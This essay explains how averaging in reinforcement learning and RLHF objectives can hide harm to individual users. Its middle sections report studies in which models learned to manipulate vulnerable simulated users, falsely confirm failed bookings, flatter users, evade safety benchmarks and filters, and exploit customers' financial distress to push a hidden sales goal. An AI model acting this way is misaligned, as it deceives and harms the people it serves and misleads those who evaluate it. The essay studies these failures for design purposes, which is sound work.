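# Ensemble averages versus individual trajectories in AI objective design

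## Averages, trajectories and how AI systems are trained

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise an expected value, which is an average over many possible outcomes, for example across many robot runs, chatbot responses or users. But a single robot has one run, and a single user has one history with the chatbot. The average can be high even if most runs end badly or a few people are seriously harmed.

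Nineteenth-century physicists working on statistical mechanics asked whether an average over time in one system matches an average across many copies of it, and ergodic theory grew out of their question. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, applied this question to economic decisions. They argued that a person who faces a gamble lives through only one sequence of outcomes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, have since asked the same question about the rewards their systems collect.

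### A coin toss that is good on average

The usual example is a repeated bet on a fair coin. A player starts with 100. Each round, heads increases the player's current wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%.

To get the expected value of a bet, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. After one round the player has either 150 or 60, so expected wealth is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 = 105. The same sum applies in every later round, and expected wealth after $T$ rounds is

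$$\mathbb{E}[W_T] = 100 \times 1.05^T.$$

That is growth of 5% a round. Two rounds have four equally likely outcomes, which leave the player with 225, 90, 90 or 36. The mean is 110.25, matching the formula, but the player loses money in three of the four cases. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A long sequence contains roughly as many heads as tails, so typical wealth falls by about 10% every two rounds, which means it is multiplied by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 each round.

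After 100 rounds, the mean wealth is about 13,150. The median, the wealth of the middle player when all players are ranked by wealth, is about 0.5. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish with more than 100, which about 14% of players get, and at least 62 to finish above the mean, which about 1% get. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly 16 players in a million who get 71 heads or more and finish with over 100 million each.

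Because so few players account for so much of the mean, a small simulation will usually fail to reproduce it. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. All ten finished with almost nothing, although expected wealth after 1,000 rounds is about 1.5 × 10²³.

Some vocabulary makes the contrast exact. A trajectory is the sequence of events in one run, here one player's sequence of tosses and gains. Write $x_i(t)$ for what player $i$ gains in round $t$. The ensemble average fixes the round and averages over many parallel players; with infinitely many players it is the expected value. The time average fixes the player and averages over the rounds, as their number becomes very large:

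$$\text{ensemble average} = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i(t), \qquad \text{time average} = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_i(t).$$

In the coin toss, the ensemble average of the gain is 5 in the first round and about 626 in the hundredth. The time average is zero. A player's wealth shrinks towards zero, so the total gain settles near −100, and dividing it by an ever larger number of rounds gives an average that approaches zero. A process is ergodic, in the sense used here, when the two averages agree with probability one, so the gains in this game are not ergodic.

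There is a quantity in the game for which the two averages do agree. The growth rate is the average change per step in the logarithm of something that compounds. For the coin toss it is

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 \approx -0.053,$$

which corresponds to the factor of 0.949 found above. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a head adds the same amount to a player's log wealth whether the player is rich or poor. Peters and Gell-Mann make much of this: the expected change in log wealth describes what happens to nearly every player in the long run, while the expected change in wealth does not. So the trouble lies less in taking an expectation than in what one takes the expectation of.

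They also toss the same coin for fixed amounts. If we scale those amounts to a start of 100, heads pays 50 and tails costs 40 in every round, however much the player has (debts are allowed). The odds and first-round payoffs are the same, but gains and losses no longer compound.

| After 100 rounds, starting from 100 | Percentages of current wealth | Fixed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 13,150 | 600 |
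| Median | about 0.5 | 600 |
| Players who are ahead | about 14% | about 86% |

When players win or lose fixed amounts, the average is a fair guide to how a player is likely to do. It can also be a fair guide in the compounding game if the players share their wealth. If a million players pool their wealth after each round and divide it equally, nearly equal numbers get heads and tails, and everyone's share grows by close to 5% a round. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an expected value can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but they set this case aside because they are studying individuals who have no such group.

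### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the system that learns is called the agent. It repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise.

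The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, such as "Heat whenever the room is below 70°F." A policy may also choose at random, with a set probability for each action. The return is the total reward along one trajectory, so a thermostat that keeps the room in range for 90 steps out of 100 has a return of 90.

One policy can produce many different trajectories, because the environment is partly random and the policy may be too. Let $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ stand for the state, action and reward at step $t$. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under the policy $\pi$ is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of every action the policy takes and of every change of state that follows:

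$$P(\tau\mid\pi) = P(s_0)\times \pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\times \pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\times\cdots$$

The standard objective weights the return of each trajectory by this probability, adds everything up, and looks for the policy with the highest total:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad R(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The symbol $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward. In tasks with no natural end, discounting also keeps the sum finite.

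Discounting weights the steps within a trajectory, but the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ still averages across trajectories. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) let the player in the coin toss stake a fraction $\alpha$ of current wealth in each round. Expected wealth is then $100\,(1+0.05\alpha)^T$, which is largest at $\alpha = 1$. Discounting does not change the best stake, because a larger stake raises the expected gain in every round and therefore raises any weighted sum of those gains. An agent that perfectly maximised expected return would bet all its wealth in every round, although the growth rate is highest at a stake of one quarter, known as the Kelly stake. For reinforcement learning in general, Baumann and colleagues regard the link between discounting and ergodicity as an open question.

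Researchers use an expected sum of rewards partly because of the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals the hypothesis covers. The paper describes a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and proves that a reward function and a discount factor can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

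Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The preferences must rank every pair of options, with ties allowed, and must not be circular. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be as good as B. Mixing the same third option into both choices must never reverse a preference. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same flip for a banana or chocolate. Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, putting the same event before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that event alone.

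The theorem supports the use of expected return because it guarantees that, for any goal that obeys the axioms, some reward function fits. But the designer may have written down a different one. If the coin player's reward is the change in log wealth instead of the change in wealth, maximising the expected sum of rewards maximises the growth rate, and the agent no longer bets everything.

Some goals break the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues count sensitivity to risk among the challenges. In their example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its mean total reward minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time. The second policy is better once the penalty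 is more than twice the variance, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers its first reward. No reward that depends on the latest step alone will produce this behaviour. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the axiom about time and suggest adding the missing history to the state.

### Learning from human comparisons

A thermostat's designer can write the reward as a rule, but nobody has a rule that scores how helpful or tactful a paragraph is. People can, however, read two paragraphs and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds a reward from such choices. Later developers followed the procedure OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. By Lambert's account, OpenAI started with a base model that could only continue a text and used about 10,000 examples to teach it to follow instructions. It then trained a reward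 model with about 33,000 prompts and ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000.

A reward model is a model that predicts how much people would prefer a response. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. With the strengths written as exponentials of the scores, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

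$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one.

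The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people pick one response over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better that response is for them. For example, nearly everyone will choose the version of an answer without the spelling mistake, so the reward model can learn a large score difference from a trivial improvement.

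The last stage trains the language model itself, which is now the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was at the start. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it rises as the new model favours responses that the old one would rarely have given. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the drift counts. *KL-regularization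 Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it preserves the model's command of language, and it discourages reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good.

The first term contains one average inside another. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) defines the value of a prompt as the expected reward over the responses the policy might give. The objective then averages these values over the prompts. For example, one model's responses to a prompt might all score 1, while another's score 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and −98 in the remaining case. The value of the prompt is 1 for both models, so expected reward does not distinguish between them.

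RLHF also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in how long a trajectory lasts. Lambert explains that the standard version has no changes of state. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one score for the whole response, which ends the episode. The next prompt comes from the dataset and does not depend on that response. Developers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but the standard objective does not follow any one person from one conversation to the next, so it would not measure small harms that compound over a year of use.

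RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also run large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. Another popular method, direct preference optimisation, solves the RLHF problem directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods change where the reward comes from or how the optimisation works, but they usually still maximise an expected value.

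### The designer's question

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. A driving policy could earn a high average return if it reached the destination very fast on half of its journeys and crashed on the other half. But the passenger takes only one of those journeys, and a high average doesn't help them if their car crashes.

The example is deliberately extreme, and a designer could object that the reward was wrong, because a large enough penalty for crashes would make the careful policy best on average too. That may be enough for cars, but it depends on the designer knowing which outcomes are ruinous and how heavily to count them. In the coin toss, the harm comes from a long run of ordinary losses, so there is no single disaster to penalise. The average is also the right measure for some people, such as an operator with thousands of delivery robots who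 can use the earnings of the working ones to replace those that break. Before settling on an objective, a designer has to work out when a policy with a good average is bad for the individual, and what the system could maximise instead.

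## Listing what an objective averages over and who bears the losses

A designer can start by writing out the objective and marking each average in it. The RLHF objective averages over prompts and over the responses to each prompt. Developers also average earlier, when they collect ratings and train the reward model, so the designer also has to trace each reward back to the people and data behind it. For each average, the designer notes what it could hide, who bears the loss when things go badly, and whether anyone else shares it.

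### Six averages

A return adds up the rewards along a run, so good steps can make up for a terrible one. Suppose a conversation scores 8 out of 10 on nine turns and 0 on the tenth, where the chatbot tells the user to stop taking their medication. Its average is 7.2, which is higher than the average of a conversation that scores 7 on every turn. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a conversation is getting worse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's language model Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users. Where the chatbot risked distorting a user's view of reality, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on.

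Reinforcement learning also averages over episodes, which are complete runs. After a crash, a simulator starts the next episode with an undamaged car, but a passenger in a real car cannot start over.

The average over responses can hide a rare terrible answer, as with the model that scored −98 once in 100 times. The user usually reads only one response, and if it is the bad one, they can't know that the model would have answered well the other 99 times.

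The average over prompts can hide poor performance on a whole subject. About 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried that risk. An average over prompts also differs from an average over users, because someone who sends 50 messages a day counts 50 times as much as someone who sends one.

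The annotators who compare responses for the reward model disagree with each other. If 70% of them prefer blunt feedback and 30% prefer gentle feedback, a reward model that fits their pooled choices scores blunt feedback about 0.85 higher for every user. Some methods of combining annotators' choices do take the minority into account. When users do the rating, the average covers only those who leave ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model for Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The reactions clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI.

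Finally, some developers train several reward models and average their scores, since any one of them may be wrong. Suppose four reward models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it −6. The mean is 0.4, so the response ranks above a dull one that all five score 0.3. But if the fifth model is right, the higher-ranked response is very bad for everyone who receives it.

| Average over | Who bears a bad outcome | Who might share the loss |
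|---|---|---|
| Time steps | The person in that run, from the bad step onwards | Nobody, unless later steps can repair the damage |
| Episodes | The passenger, patient or owner in the failed run | An insurer, or an operator with many machines |
| Sampled responses | The user who got the bad response | Nobody, unless the user asks again or checks elsewhere |
| Prompts and users | People who ask about the badly handled subject | Usually nobody |
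| Annotators | Users who agree with the outvoted annotators | Nobody, since the majority's gains do not reach them |
| Candidate reward models | All users at once, and then the developer | Nobody, because the same error affects everyone |

### The developer and the user

Suppose a chatbot makes 999 out of every 1,000 users better off by 1 unit, on some scale of welfare, and makes the remaining user worse off by 500. The average is a gain of about 0.5. With a million users, the average will almost always lie between 0.45 and 0.55. But no individual user gains 0.5. About 999,000 people gain 1, and about 1,000 lose 500.

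The developer receives something close to the ensemble average, while each user lives one trajectory. The developer can use subscriptions from users who stay to cover the cost of losing those who leave. Such pooling is a standard reason for maximising expected value, but here it works only for the developer, because none of the benefit to the 999 satisfied users is passed on to the one who is worse off.

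The contrast has limits. A developer bears some individual losses, for example when a harmed user sues. The calculation also assumes that outcomes for different users are independent, but often they aren't, because users talk to copies of the same model and a faulty update reaches them all at once.

Developers also rarely observe their users' welfare. They observe ratings and how often people come back, and a user may give a high rating to a response that harms them.

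### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings in two-turn conversations. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down.

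The researchers then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and does not need pairs of responses to the same prompt. KTO made the model more likely to reply as it had in the top conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the bottom ones. The updated model talked to new simulated users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

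There were four environments, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them:

- In the therapy environment, users wanted support for something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence. The model learned to encourage them. It told one simulated pharmacist, who was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for scratch cards, that this would be more like a loan, and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.
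- In the booking environment, the tool for making reservations always failed, and users could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In the advice environment, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
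- In the political environment, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, but in these first experiments every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded them. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so they made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that the model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. A background note, like the memory a chatbot keeps about a user, described each gameable user as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and each of the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged the gameable users' harmful plans and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

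The reason is visible in the objective. If a fraction $p$ of users is gameable, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{gameable}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{not gameable}].$$

A model that can tell the groups apart can raise the first term without lowering the second. The best policy is then the same whether the group makes up 2% or 50% of users, and a smaller group only means fewer examples to learn from. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, extra reward from some users comes with lost reward from the rest, so a small group creates little incentive to misbehave.

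Williams and colleagues also varied how easily the model could tell the groups apart. When the notes mentioned only a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes used the word "gullible", perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another version, half the users were gameable but the opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify the gameable users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

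Standard tests missed most of this. The researchers ran two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and one for toxic language. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and models trained with only 2% gameable users matched it. The benchmarks consist of quiz questions, pieces of work to comment on and unfinished sentences, none of which contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

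Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce harm in the therapy environment, even when it made up to three quarters of the data. It improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about reservations, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. In the therapy and political environments, the filter removed the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

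The experiment shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up smoking on a chatbot's advice don't reliably rate it more highly. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing cost and ethical problems. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies and that some cue identifies them. Both assumptions seem plausible to me for a large chatbot, but a simulation cannot establish either.

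*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later extended the experiment by adding non-gameable users to the environments and comparing models of several sizes and families. Safety training reduced harmful behaviour in some environments and increased it in others, depending on how the environment was designed.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied newer models without training them. They gave 15 models a hidden instruction to sell a particular option, always one the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher said that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

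Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no issue. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who said they did. The results show that most of these models can already exploit a weakness that a customer discloses, so they would not have to learn the skill from scratch if an objective rewarded it. The goal came from an instruction, so this is not evidence that training on feedback produces targeting.

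### Training on the approval of real users

Companies have also trained models on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues combined a reward model that predicted Love reactions with separate ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love got 28% more of these reactions than the baseline. Its average helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much weight on Love could make a model keep signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

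They also averaged the predicted score over 10,000 fixed prompts. Across ten earlier models, this average had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions. They proposed using it to block bad releases, alongside checks on safety and helpfulness. It would block a model that pleased people less overall, but a model that delighted nearly everyone and harmed a few would pass unless another check caught it.

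In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

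Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial by aggregate measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

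OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Both accounts describe a general shift in behaviour, not a model that singled out vulnerable users as the one in the simulations did. Still, encouragement to act on impulse is presumably more dangerous for someone in a crisis than for someone planning a holiday.

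Ratings of Claude show a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their values, often because they already regretted it. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the comparison does not prove that people preferred risky replies.

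They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies, they generated 32 responses and used the reward model to pick the best. The selected responses were about as risky as responses picked at random. The reward model therefore gave little protection against risky replies, though it did not push the chatbot towards them in the way raw user ratings might.

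### From percentages to people

A harm that barely moves an average can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to Sharma and colleagues, and the table uses 800 million to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

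| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.05%, counting implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The choice of average matters here too, since the figure for psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message.

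These numbers measure how common the signs are among users, not how much harm the chatbot causes. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will be psychotic or suicidal in any given week whether or not they use ChatGPT, and some of them may get useful help from it. But the figures do show that a model's behaviour towards people in crisis affects a population the size of a large city, even though it barely changes an average over messages.

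### Clinical evidence

In 2026, clinicians began to publish more evidence on whether chatbots make people ill, including reports of single cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He entered a psychiatric ward and recovered. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

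In other cases the illness had a separate cause or had already begun. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who improved little after six weeks of medication while spending most evenings alone with an AI. Such reports detail what happened to one person but cannot show what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

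*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) looked systematically for such cases in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. In 18 of them, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusions. Only three fitted the pattern of Østergaard's patient, in which a chatbot sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person.

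Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless AI use. Study coauthor Julia Sheffield suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that this is because early psychosis is confusing and people going through it are eager for answers.

The study probably missed cases, since it could find only those in which a clinician had recorded the patient's use of AI. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the figures are hard to compare because theirs is the share of psychiatric patients with a documented worsening over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users with possible symptoms in one week. Most of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point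 to that model's sycophancy but accept that their design cannot establish a cause. Chatbot use was also growing quickly over the same period.

People at risk of psychosis may also be unusually heavy users of chatbots. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early symptoms with a questionnaire. High scorers were no more likely than the rest to have tried a chatbot, but among those who had, 22% of high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. If a company samples its training data from conversations, high scorers will have a disproportionate influence on the model, and their approval may be the least reliable guide to what is good for them. Because the survey was conducted at a single time, it can't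 show whether heavy use worsens the symptoms or the symptoms lead people to use chatbots more.

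## Testing whether the average describes any single trajectory

After listing the averages in an objective, a designer can test whether the expected reward describes any single run. The result affects what to do next. Sometimes expected value favours a ruinous policy only because the horizon is too short, and a longer one corrects the choice. In the coin toss, a longer horizon does not help, because expected value favours betting everything at every horizon.

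### When the two averages agree

Baumann and colleagues define a strong and an asymptotic version of ergodicity for rewards. Fix a policy and write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The reward process is strongly ergodic if, with probability one,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

It is asymptotically ergodic if the expected reward only has to approach the time average eventually:

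$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k.$$

For example, suppose a warehouse robot is either working or under repair. At each step, a working robot has a 10% chance of breaking down, and a broken one has a 40% chance of returning to work. A working robot earns 10 points a step, and a broken one earns none. If a whole fleet starts out working, its average reward is 10 at first, then 9, 8.5 and 8.25, and it settles at 8. Each robot works for an average of 10 steps before breaking down and then spends an average of 2.5 steps under repair, so over a long life it works 80% of the time and its own average is also 8. These rewards are asymptotically ergodic but not strongly ergodic, because the fleet's early averages are above 8. If 80% of the fleet had started out working and 20% under repair, the rewards would also be strongly ergodic.

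The robot's condition is a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. Researchers also call a Markov chain "ergodic" when every state can lead to every other and the chain does not repeat in a fixed cycle. This is a property of the states, not the rewards, so the rewards can be ergodic even when the chain is not. For example, if a machine has several states but never leaves the one it starts in, its chain is not ergodic, but its rewards are ergodic if every state gives 1 point per step.

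Baumann and colleagues prove two theorems that connect these ideas. Both assume finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the latest action and change of state.

- If the chain is ergodic and the starting state comes from its stationary distribution, the rewards are strongly ergodic. The stationary distribution is the mix of states that stays the same from one step to the next, such as 80% working and 20% under repair.
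- If the chain has a single recurrent class and does not repeat in a fixed cycle, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic from any starting state. A recurrent class is a group of states that can all reach one another and that a trajectory cannot leave.

When there is only one recurrent class, every trajectory ends up in it and returns to each of its states again and again. What happens after each return depends only on the current state, not on how the chain got there. The stretches between returns to a given state are therefore independent rounds with the same odds, and averaging over those rounds in one long trajectory gives the same answer as averaging over many robots. What happens before the trajectory enters the class affects only a finite number of steps, so it doesn't change an average over infinitely many.

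The condition about cycles rules out cases in which the ensemble average never settles. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave language models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another word with the same total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up going back and forth between "attitude" and "discipline". If a model alternated strictly between two words and only one of them earned a point, every trajectory would average half a point over time, but the expected reward at each step would keep switching between 0 and 1.

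The ensemble and time averages can agree even when every trajectory ends badly. Suppose nobody can repair a broken warehouse robot. "Broken" is then an absorbing state, which forms a recurrent class by itself. Every robot eventually breaks, so the fleet's average reward and each robot's time average both fall to 0. The rewards are still asymptotically ergodic because the two averages converge to the same value.

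Learning theory has a similar problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) discusses an agent that faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some theorists compare an agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has chosen the bad action is performing perfectly, because nothing it does now can change its reward.

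### How agreement breaks down

Compounding is one cause. In the coin toss, each reward depends on current wealth and therefore on all the earlier rewards. A designer can add wealth to the state, but wealth never settles into a stationary distribution, so the theorems still don't apply. An AI system that trades with its own profits faces the same dynamics. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-agnostic solutions for deep reinforcement learning in non-ergodic contexts*, let an agent choose between a safe action, which multiplies its wealth by $r_{\text{safe}}$, and a risky one. The risky action multiplies wealth by a low factor $r_1$ with probability $p$ and by a high factor $r_2$ otherwise. Expected value and long-run growth recommend switching to the safe action at different values of $p$:

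$$p_E = \frac{r_2 - r_{\text{safe}}}{r_2 - r_1}, \qquad p_T = \frac{\ln r_2 - \ln r_{\text{safe}}}{\ln r_2 - \ln r_1}.$$

When the coin toss multiplies wealth by 0.6 or 1.5 and the safe action leaves it unchanged, $p_E$ is about 56% and $p_T$ about 44%. A fair coin's 50% lies between them, so taking the bet maximizes expected value but not long-run growth. Verbruggen and colleagues found that neural-network agents given standard training also missed the growth-optimal policy, so a more powerful learner does not solve the problem.

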